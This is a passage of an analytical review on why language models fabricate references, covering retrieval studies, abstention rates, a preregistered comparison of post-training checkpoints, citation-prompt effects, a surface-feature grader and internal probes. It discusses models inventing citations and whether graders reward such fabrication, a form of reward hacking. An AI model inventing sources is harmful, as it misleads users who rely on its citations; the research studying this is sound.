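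A model that can look up a reference does not need to have memorized it. If missing knowledge were the whole cause, retrieval should almost eliminate fabricated references.

The figures most often cited against this view come from legal research. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked 202 questions of three commercial tools that search legal databases before answering. They found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Naboulsi lists these rates alongside the shares of references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented, but the two sets of figures measure quite different things.

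Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement about the law or cited a source that did not support its claims, so an answer could fail without citing an invented case. In one example, they asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. LexisNexis's tool replied with a real case that another judge had decided, which is an unsupported citation rather than a fabricated reference. In another example, Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

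The questions were also deliberately difficult. About a third concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and a tenth rested on a false premise. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The study shows that legal answers still contain many errors with retrieval, but it gives no rate for invented cases. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues accept that claim only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

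In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) come closer to measuring fabrication by models that can search. They tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If an address did not work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the page as real but since gone, and otherwise they classed the address as invented.

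By this measure, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were invented. The method counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, but it misses any invented address that opens. Research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. That difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the models with ordinary search.

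These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and their rates are not directly comparable with those for biomedical references, because one study counted web addresses and the other counted titles. Still, the rates with search are much lower than the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues found for 2026 models without search. Retrieval seems to remove most fabrication, as the capability view predicts.

That view less easily explains why any invented addresses remain, since a system that has just retrieved a page could copy its address. Rao and colleagues suggest that models may blend the addresses of several pages as they write, and that OpenAI's agent may do better because it can cite only pages it has visited. When they gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead addresses fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, had the same tool but kept proposing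 addresses that the tool had already flagged, so using such a tool also takes some capability.

### Why a model guesses when it could abstain

Missing knowledge explains why a model's guess is wrong, but not why the model guesses when it could say that it does not know or leave the reference out.

The pretraining theorems do not answer this objection. They treat "I don't know" as a valid response, and Kalai and colleagues point out in their preprint that a model which always gave it would make no errors. Such a model would be useless for predicting text, so pretraining does not produce one. Post-training can make a model abstain far more often than abstentions appear in its training text, but developers have a reason to avoid this when benchmarks score an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

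Models can leave references out when told to. In the audit of ten models, none of the 3,030 responses to "unprompted" questions contained a formal citation. The paper concludes that asking for references causes models to invent them. But according to its appendix, the instructions for these questions told the models not to cite any papers. This weakens the conclusion, because the result doesn't show what models do when nobody mentions references.

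Some differences between models also seem to reflect willingness to answer more than knowledge. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate in the audit, but this seems to be because it cited less rather than because it remembered more. It gave only 3,555 references, about half as many as most of the other models, and even under the looser rule, it produced fewer real references than eight of the other nine. DeepSeek V3.1 produced more than twice as many real references as GPT-5-mini, but also more than three times as many that the audit could not confirm.

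In Topaz and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of its responses, saying that it could not give reliable details, and fabricated in only 10.2%, the lowest rate of the 26 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in 14.9%, and every other model in fewer than 3%, including Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same series. Less knowledge alone is unlikely to explain why Opus 4.8 declined so much more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic more probably changed something in training that affects when the model abstains.

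The other models might have abstained more often if the prompts had encouraged it. Topaz and colleagues asked for a complete reference. Smith and colleagues demanded ten references and no commentary, and recorded one refusal in 912 prompts. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if unsure, but most of its references contained wrong details.

A defender of the capability view can reply that abstaining well is itself a capability. When Opus 4.8 did give a reference, 21.3% of its answers were fabricated, compared with 13.0% of all responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Opus 4.8 evidently did not decline in exactly the cases where it would have invented a reference. To do so, a model needs an internal signal that separates the references it remembers from those it is making up. If models lack this signal, their failure to abstain is another limit on their capabilities, but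 if they have it, the capability view cannot explain why they still write invented references.

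## Does post-training raise fabrication when knowledge is held fixed?

Models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining. When developers publish copies of a model from before and after each post-training stage, researchers can ask every copy for the same references. The copies share nearly all of their knowledge, so if they fabricate at very different rates, the cause is probably something other than knowledge that changed in post-training.

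Naboulsi made the most direct comparison of this kind so far, and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan in May 2026, before putting the questions to any model. The study also tested how prompt wording affects fabrication, whether a simple automatic grader would give higher ratings to models that fabricate, and whether a model's internal states differ when it fabricates.

### Questions, models and prompts

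The 900 questions are split equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, such as scientific papers with at least 1,000 citations. Another 100 concern real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and the last 100 are unanswerable because the works they concern do not exist. To make sure these works were not real, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and used software to reject any candidate too close in meaning to a real paper. The real works all date from before 2023, early enough to have been in every model's training text.

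The models are twelve checkpoints, or saved copies, from three open families: OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 8 billion, and Tülu 3 with 70 billion. Each family includes a base model and copies saved after imitation, preference training and the final stage, which for Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. The neutral prompt was the question alone. The citation prompt added a request for at least two academic citations in a standard format. The abstention prompt added that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The length prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and did not mention sources.

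Software looked up the references, and a language model with web search rechecked the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one invented reference, so an answer with no references counted as not fabricated.

Naboulsi predicted that if missing knowledge were the only cause of fabrication, a model should behave much the same when asked about obscure works as when asked about nonexistent ones, because it probably hasn't memorized the former and can't have memorized the latter. If training had rewarded fabrication, Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most steeply on obscure works, where a source exists but the model probably can't recall it.

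### What changed from stage to stage

On obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated reference rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final ones. But it rose about as steeply on well-known works, so the registered prediction failed. In simplified form, leaving out terms for the field and for individual models and questions, Naboulsi fitted

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a_k+(b+d_k)\,s$$

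where P is the probability of a fabricated answer, s is the training stage (0 for the base model, 3 for the final one) and k is the kind of question. The slope for well-known works is b, and d_k is the extra slope for each other kind. The estimate of b was 0.88, so the odds of fabrication multiplied by about 2.4 at each stage. The extra slope for obscure works was only 0.08, which was not statistically significant. For unanswerable questions it was −0.36, perhaps because fabrication there started higher and had less room to rise.

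This null result was weak evidence because it came from only twelve checkpoints, while the registered plan called for 23. With twelve, the test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the planned size, or 54% after correction for multiple tests. After seeing the result, Naboulsi added three of the missing checkpoints (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B), which raised those chances to 83% and 69%. The extra slope for obscure works was then slightly negative.

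The failed prediction is evidence against targeted reward hacking, but only weak evidence against the reward explanations considered so far. If graders never look up references, fabrication should rise across all three kinds of question, as it did.

The prediction from missing knowledge doesn't fit well either. With the neutral prompt, the models fabricated 29% of answers about obscure works and 55% of answers to unanswerable questions. They may have known some of the obscure works, or found real related ones to cite. Knowledge still matters, since the rate for well-known works was only 16%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a similar pattern in Linardon and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, which fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

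The rise seems to have a simpler explanation, based on the rates for each checkpoint over all questions and prompts. The last column below divides the share of fabricated answers by the share of answers with any reference.

| Model and stage | Answers with any reference | Fabricated answers | Fabricated share of answers with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| After imitation | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
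| After preference training | 76.1% | 49.4% | 65% |
| Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B, base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| After imitation | 61.5% | 35.6% | 58% |
| After preference training | 79.8% | 51.1% | 64% |
| Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B, base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| After imitation | 66.6% | 28.5% | 43% |
| After preference training | 84.1% | 40.7% | 48% |
| Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

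In two of the three families, an answer with references was about as likely to include a fabricated one at the end of training as at the start. Post-training mainly made these models cite more often. The smaller Tülu 3 was the only model whose references also became clearly less reliable by this measure.

The comparison is rough because base models gave references on a different mix of questions and prompts than later checkpoints did. Later checkpoints also put more references in each answer, giving each answer more chances to include an invented one. The larger Tülu 3 averaged about 1.3 references per answer that cited anything as a base model and 1.6 at the final checkpoint, so the share of its references that were invented may even have fallen.

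This result fits the capability explanation better than the headline result does. Post-training apparently added little knowledge of references, and models that had seldom cited began to cite regularly. As Naboulsi also stresses, the base models' low fabrication rates therefore don't show that those models were careful.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *AbstentionBench*. They gave the Tülu 3 checkpoints questions that call for abstention, such as those with false premises or no known answer, and counted a response as an abstention only if it expressed uncertainty or explained why the model could not answer. On most kinds of question, abstention improved through imitation and preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The main exception was questions that left out necessary context, where abstention dropped sharply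 during imitation training. In most of these situations, base models evidently say "I don't know" less often than post-trained models, even though they invent fewer references.

### Why the rise begins before preference training

In each family, 60% to 68% of the total rise in fabrication had occurred by the end of imitation training. Preference training then added 12 to 16 percentage points, so it may well contribute but can't be the sole cause.

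*Stick to What You Know* (2026) suggests one way imitation could cause fabrication: if the example answers contain facts the base model never learned, the model may learn to answer confidently beyond its knowledge. Hallucination fell when the examples were rewritten to contain only claims the base model could consistently recall. *TruthRL* (2025) also found that ordinary imitation raised both accuracy and hallucination, especially when the model had no retrieved documents. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a study of questions about time, models still answered too many unanswerable questions after imitation training that included abstentions.

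None of these studies tested references, but the explanation easily applies to them. An example answer with five obscure references teaches a model to supply five references, even if the model has no memory of the works. This mismatch between the examples and the model's knowledge can lead to fabrication even if no grader prefers invented references.

Graders may still have influenced this stage indirectly, through the models that wrote most of Tülu 3's example answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that 100,000 of the roughly 939,000 prompts came from a collection of users' conversations with GPT-4. GPT-4 had already gone through preference training, so a model that imitates its answers could pick up habits that graders had rewarded. The early rise counts against blaming Tülu 3's own preference training alone, but it does not rule out an effect of earlier graders.

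For the later stages, *Tulu 3* reports benchmark scores for the same checkpoints, which help show what else changed. PopQA tests factual knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Measure | 8B: imitation → preference → final | 70B: imitation → preference → final |
|---|---|---|
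| Fabricated answers | 35.6% → 51.1% → 52.8% | 28.5% → 40.7% → 40.7% |
| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 |

Fabrication rose during preference training while factual knowledge stayed nearly flat, so a loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the rise. In both models, the AlpacaEval score jumped at the same stage as fabrication and then levelled off. We would expect this if preference training taught the models to write answers that judges like, including answers with references. But many things change at once during that stage, and two models from one recipe aren't enough to tell which change raised fabrication.

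Preference training raised the larger model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.7 to 67.9, while its rate of fabricated answers rose by 12 points. The developers would not have seen the rise in fabrication from the truthfulness scores.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that GPT-4o graded Tülu 3's preference data. As a model judge, GPT-4o probably missed most invented references to obscure works. The program checks in the final stage did not cover references, and fabrication barely changed in that stage.

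Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked the 8B Tülu 3 checkpoints 22,267 short factual questions. They counted wrong answers to which the model had assigned an average probability of at least 95% per token. These confident errors rose from 63 for the base model to 258 after imitation, 621 after preference training and 852 for the final model. Confident right answers also became more common, but the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4% to 13%.

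This is consistent with Naboulsi's account, in which the problem starts with imitation and grows during preference training. But the count kept growing in the final stage, unlike the rate of fabricated references. The count measures misplaced confidence, which can increase even if the number of wrong answers does not. The paper's tables also give between 23 and 63 such errors for the same base model, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

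The effect may depend on the post-training method. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reasoning models became more accurate on short factual questions when developers trained them first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, but mostly became less accurate when developers used only one of the two. The tests measured only whether answers were right, so lower accuracy could reflect lost knowledge, more guessing, or both.

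### What a request for citations does

Naboulsi changed only the prompt, holding both knowledge and training fixed. When the prompt included a request for citations, the estimated rate of fabricated answers rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points overall and by more than 40 points in each of the three fields.

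Every result has two versions because a hand check revealed a fault in the citation lookup. The registered version accepted every reference that the databases had apparently confirmed, while the corrected version, which gives the figures above, re-examined most of them. In the registered version, post-trained models rose from 31.7% to 57.2%, and the difference from base models was 33.5 points, which is smaller than in the corrected version but still large.

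Length explains only part of the effect of asking for citations. Such requests may lead to longer answers with more room for references, which the length prompt tests. Post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of answers to the length prompt, compared with 73.8% for the citation prompt. The gap was 28.4 points in the corrected version and 12.6 in the registered one. Longer answers still contained more fabrication than neutral ones.

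The rates differ considerably by kind of question. These figures combine base and post-trained models:

| Kind of question | Neutral | Citation prompt | Length prompt | Abstention prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

Asking for citations had its largest effect on questions about well-known works, where lack of knowledge should matter least. One likely reason is that the prompt required at least two citations, but each of these questions was built around a single work, so a model that correctly cited a famous paper still needed another reference to comply. The requirement for academic citations may have been especially unsuitable for questions about court cases, where the rate tripled from 17.9% to 53.7%.

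On unanswerable questions, the length prompt produced more fabrication than the citation prompt. Asking for citations matters more than asking for length on average, but perhaps not when there is nothing correct to cite.

Base models fabricated less under the citation prompt because they mostly stopped giving references. This drop is therefore a poor measure of honesty, and it makes the contrast with post-trained models look larger than the post-trained models' rise of about 40 points.

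One of the models added later also did not show this fall. Qwen2.5 72B, which Alibaba released as a base model, rose from 47.8% fabricated answers under the neutral prompt to 71.7% under the citation prompt, much like a post-trained model. Across all fifteen checkpoints, post-trained models rose from 35.2% to 74.9%, almost the same as before, while base models fell only from 11.9% to 10.1%. The difference between the two changes shrank to 41.5 percentage points.

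Naboulsi does not know why this checkpoint behaved differently, but Alibaba's reports suggest a possible reason. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) say they included instruction data in Qwen2's pretraining, as they had for earlier Qwen models. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) adds that an instruction-trained Qwen2 model wrote some of the pretraining text for Qwen2.5. The "base" model may therefore have learned to answer requests before post-training began. This is conjecture, but if it is right, a model can learn to invent references on request without undergoing preference training itself.

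### Plain instruction-following

Post-training could produce the prompt result without rewarding fabrication. It teaches models to do what users ask, so a model asked for two citations will try to supply two, even if it remembers only one suitable work and has to invent the other.

The citation prompt raised fabrication in models that follow instructions but not in most base models, which often ignore instructions. The abstention prompt lowered fabrication on unanswerable questions from 55.0% to 13.9%, so the same models could leave references out when told that uncertainty was acceptable. Some checkpoints responded to the abstention prompt much more than others.

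*According to* (2023) provides a harmless example of the same behaviour. Researchers prompted two versions of Google's T5 model to ground their answers in Wikipedia. The request roughly doubled the amount of Wikipedia text that the instruction-trained version reproduced, but hardly affected the other version. Better compliance meant more real source text in this case, but it could lead a model to make up a source when it doesn't remember a suitable one.

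The length prompt can't rule out instruction-following as the explanation, because it controls only for verbosity. Even the rise under the neutral prompt may have the same cause. Naboulsi treats the references in those answers as unprompted, but also describes the questions as asking for citations. If they do, a model that has learned to follow instructions would give more references under every prompt.

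Better instruction-following probably doesn't explain all of the rise in fabrication. In the 70B Tülu 3, fabrication rose by 12 points during preference training, while the IFEval score rose by only half a point. However, IFEval mostly tests requirements that a program can check, such as length or format, so it could miss a change in how readily a model supplies requested content.

The instruction-following explanation is also compatible with the view that graders fail to penalize invented references. Preference training could teach a model to meet a request partially, by giving one real reference and admitting that it knows no other. But graders would have to prefer that answer to one with an invented second reference, which they are unlikely to do if they don't look references up. The explanation is mainly an alternative to the stronger view that graders favour answers because they contain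 references.

### Would a simple grader prefer the models that fabricate?

Naboulsi built a small preference model to see if a grader that ignored whether cited works existed would favour post-trained models. It scored an answer on four surface features: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible their authors looked, and how plausible their venues looked. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 answers from the Tülu 3 families, half of them from post-trained checkpoints, and tested it on 3,600 pairs from OLMo 2, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final model.

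The preference model chose the final model's answer 86% of the time. When Naboulsi kept only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 52%. Naboulsi concluded that such a grader rewards the number of citations rather than convincing detail.

The 86% is weaker evidence about real graders than it might seem. The study describes no human or model judgements in the training data, so the preference model apparently learned which surface features distinguish post-trained answers from base ones, and the same features distinguished them in another family. This is unsurprising, since the final OLMo 2 model gives references in 76% of its answers and the base model in 5%. The result doesn't show whether graders reward those features, and the votes from Search Arena and SciArena differ on that.

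The 52% is also weak evidence that convincing detail doesn't matter, because 856 of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations were ties, which counted as half a win for each side. The final model gave no references in about 850 of its answers, so nearly all of the ties were probably pairs in which neither answer had any. The preference model chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48 pairs. This suggests that the other features have some effect, but 48 pairs are too few to measure it.

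Much of the citation prompt's effect seems to come from the number of references. In the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, the prompt multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced this to 2.28. However, the prompt increases that number, and an answer with more references has more chances to include an invented one. The adjusted figure therefore doesn't separate a tendency to cite more from a tendency to invent a larger share of citations.

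### An experiment that would separate the explanations

All the checkpoints are open models from 2024 with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the planned tests of closed models never took place. Newer models can behave differently. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, declined to give about half of the references that Topaz and colleagues requested. Only Naboulsi labelled references by hand to validate the software, which was wrong for about one in five of the references it called fabricated. The large differences between stages and prompts are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

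A bigger limitation for explaining the cause is that Naboulsi compared finished checkpoints and never changed a reward. To find out what preference training contributes, researchers could start from a single imitation-trained checkpoint and train three copies of it on the same prompts:

- For one copy, graders would compare answers from the text alone, as they usually do.
- For another, graders would compare the same answers but also see an existence check for every reference.
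- For the last, none of the answers would contain references.

If the later rise comes from better instruction-following in general, the copy trained without references should fabricate about as much when asked for citations as the copy with ordinary graders. If it comes from graders favouring references, the copy with ordinary graders should fabricate more. The copy with existence checks would show whether those checks can prevent the problem. A low rate in that copy alone would not identify the original cause, because a penalty can reduce fabrication whatever caused it.

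Most of the rise occurs during imitation, so that stage needs its own test. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on ordinary example answers and another on the same answers, keeping only the references that the base model can recall. *Stick to What You Know* did something similar for factual claims. Changing the reward is also practical at this scale. *TruthRL* used a reward designed for truthfulness, which reduced hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 24.1% on a question-answering benchmark with retrieved documents.

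Each copy should be trained several times, since results can vary between runs, and researchers should report both the share of references that are invented and the share of answers that contain an invented reference. A fair comparison of how often the base model and its post-trained versions invent references also requires the base model to cite regularly. Worked examples with real references would get it to do so. Huang and colleagues used a similar method, putting two worked examples before each factual question so that their base models would answer in the right form.

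## Can models tell their invented references from real ones?

If a model has a usable internal signal that a reference is invented, the problem is training that doesn't use it. If the model has no such signal, it can invent fewer references only by also leaving out real ones, and someone has to look references up to tell which are real.

Most studies rate such a signal by its *AUC* (area under the curve). Suppose that every reference gets a score s for how likely it is to be invented. Then

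$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{invented}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{invented}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

for one invented and one real reference picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the references, so it does not tell a developer how high a score should make the model abstain.

### Asking a model about its own references

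The best-known early test used models that are now long out of date. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models suggest five reference titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact phrase found nothing. By that measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%.

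They then had each model check its own titles without outside help, using two methods. In the first, they asked the model directly, ten times, whether a title existed, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. In the second, they asked the model in three separate sessions who had written the work, then had the same model estimate how much the three author lists overlapped. The lists should match if the model has learned about the paper and vary if it is making the authors up.

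For GPT-4, the best direct question had an AUC of 0.887, and the question about authors had an AUC of 0.878. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the question about authors worked better than the direct ones. Neither kind of question was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

A model can also be consistently wrong. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. In other cases, a model recognized a real title but could not recall its authors, so the method wrongly flagged the title as invented.

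Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the problem may lie more in how models generate text than in training or in what they store. Rao and colleagues similarly take the result as a sign that models contain enough information to avoid inventing references but don't use it while writing. That interpretation seems too strong for the question about authors, because comparing three sessions produces evidence that no single session contains. It is more plausible for the direct question, which worked just as well for GPT-4. Even then, the model answered the question only after the title had been written.

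Checking consistency still helps with newer models. With open rubrics, Kalai and colleagues used a check that compares two answers to the same question, and it reduced errors in four models from 2025. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that agreement between different models also helps, with the accuracy of references rising from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same one. But that doesn't show whether a single model can recognize its own invented references.

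*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's references became more verifiable with more reasoning. The model may have been rejecting doubtful references, or it may have been recalling more real ones.

### Reading a signal from inside the model

Without asking a model anything, researchers can look for a signal that it distinguishes invented references from real ones. At each layer, the model computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers, for every token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true.

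Naboulsi tried two probes on the final 8B Tülu 3 model. One was trained on 4,026 true and false statements about science and common misconceptions. It separated new true and false statements of the same kind with an AUC of 0.947, but its AUC on the model's own references was only 0.434. That is no better than guessing, since probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625. Using a different layer of the network never raised the AUC on references above 0.528.

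For the other probe, Naboulsi took 4,587 references from the model's answers, about half of them invented, and trained the probe on half of the set. On the rest, which came from different questions, its AUC was 0.886.

Because models invent more references on harder questions, the probe could have been detecting difficulty. To test this, Naboulsi measured how often the 8B base model gave any reference for each question and trained a third probe to predict that rate. This probe had an AUC of 0.522 at picking out invented references. On obscure and unanswerable questions alone, its AUC was 0.530, compared with 0.895 for the probe trained on references. Difficulty measured this way doesn't explain the result, but the measure is crude. It uses four answers per question from a model that rarely cites anything, and whether such a model cites may have little to do with how hard a reference is to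 recall.

Naboulsi stresses that a readable signal doesn't show that the model knows a reference is fake. Hidden states carry information about the text itself, so a probe can pick up on anything visible in the reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* trained a classifier on the text of references alone and got an AUC of 0.876, or 0.834 on references from models it had not seen. The classifier relied mainly on the number of authors, which was lower in invented references. The two studies used different references, so the similarity between 0.876 and 0.886 may be a coincidence. But Naboulsi reports no text-only classifier for comparison, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add to what is visible in the text.

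The labels may also have raised the probe's accuracy. When a language model rechecked doubtful references for Naboulsi, it passed 57% of the court cases but only 27% of the medical works, so a probe could gain some accuracy just by recognizing the field.

The result also does not show that the model uses the signal, because Naboulsi read the hidden states but did not change them to see if the model would behave differently. The probe averages over all of a reference's tokens, so its score is available only once the reference is complete. Naboulsi lacked the computing power to run the planned test on the 70B model, and used a compressed copy of the 8B model for the same reason.

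### Larger models and separate parts of a reference

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on longer answers and larger models. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in each answer and label those it could not support. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and one that also slightly adjusted the model reached 0.90. Comparing several sampled answers reached only 0.71. That method is a more elaborate version of the idea behind Agrawal and colleagues' question about authors. All these figures cover names, dates and citations together.

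The probes worked almost as well on text from other models, typically losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC, so they don't depend on the model remembering what it made up. They may be detecting cues in the text, or whether the model recognizes the names in it. Probes on larger models did better, which is consistent with detecting recognition, but those probes also had more adjustable parameters, which could also explain the improvement.

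An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of invented items when allowed to flag 10% of genuine ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 references are invented and the same rates apply. Leaving out every flagged reference would remove 14 invented ones and 8 real ones, and 6 of the remaining 78 would still be invented. The loss was greater on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, where a meaningful reduction in errors meant giving up about half of the correct answers.

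Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained separate probes to detect errors in the title, authors, venue, year and DOI of references generated by Qwen2.5 32B. Each probe had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own part of the reference, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other parts. A probe that detects invented titles is therefore almost useless for detecting invented authors, which makes it less surprising that Naboulsi's general truthfulness probe failed. Broader training may help. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on many kinds of names and facts, and those probes could also detect wrong answers in mathematics.

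Chen and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity. For each part of a reference, they found between 30 and 224 neurons, out of about 1.8 million, whose activity predicted errors. Silencing the neurons for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and silencing those for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. The same treatment made years and venues slightly less accurate. Each condition had only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references.

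Amplifying the neurons had a much larger effect. At four times their normal activity, the title neurons reduced the share of correct titles to 4.7%. But the researchers didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, only silenced them, so some of the drop could come from general damage to the model.

### Recognizing a name is not the same as remembering a paper

The best evidence that a model uses a signal of this kind comes from questions about people, films, songs and cities. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into separate features. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature was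 active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another for the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, the 2B chat model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It even refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the feature for known names made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

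The sparse autoencoders learned these features from the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. If so, post-training can teach a model to abstain by using a signal that pretraining has already produced.

References are harder because the unfamiliar name in those questions was already in the prompt. When a user asks for sources on a topic, the model has no unfamiliar title to recognize until it has written one. The topic and the authors may also be famous even if the paper doesn't exist, as with Hillier and Lieberman. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. If so, an invented reference assembled from pieces of real ones could look much like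 a remembered one internally.

Recognition also doesn't fully determine whether a model invents an answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models 15 kinds of question about made-up entities, such as which instrument a person played. All the entities were unfamiliar to the models, but how often the models invented an answer depended strongly on the kind of question. They did so more often when a simple linear calculation on the model's representation of the name could produce an answer (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). Lu and colleagues caution that this is not direct evidence of the cause.

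*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that a probe of a small Gemma model's internal activity could distinguish obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.993). But the pattern that detected unfamiliar entities differed from the one that controlled whether the model hallucinated, so even a very accurate probe may not help stop a model from inventing things.

### Whether post-training harms the signal

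Post-training might also damage a signal that the base model had. Most of the evidence concerns calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

Poor calibration matters less for abstention than the order of the model's confidence scores. Suppose a model has 40% confidence in one reference and 60% in another, and training raises these to 90% and 95%. The model is now overconfident, but the order, and therefore the AUC, is unchanged. A developer could compensate by raising the confidence threshold for citing a reference, but no threshold would help if training scrambled the order.

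Post-training seems to make models overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that imitation and preference training make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. It attributes part of the problem to the chat format, because models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Rewards may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct.

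There is less evidence that training scrambles how a model's confidence ranks right and wrong answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared copies of Qwen3 4B trained on the same data in different ways. Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate but left its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones almost unchanged (0.806 before, 0.809 after). Imitation training produced well-calibrated confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, though, so the experiment can't show whether that earlier round did any harm. *BaseCal* (2026) uses a post-trained model's hidden states to recover better calibration, which suggests that they retain useful information even when the model's stated confidence is unreliable.

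The effect also depends on the reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made models more overconfident in mathematics, although their confidence was already far from their accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) instead used a model's own confidence signal as the reward and improved calibration without reducing accuracy. These experiments used trivia, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and confidence in a reference may behave differently.

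### What each explanation gains and loses

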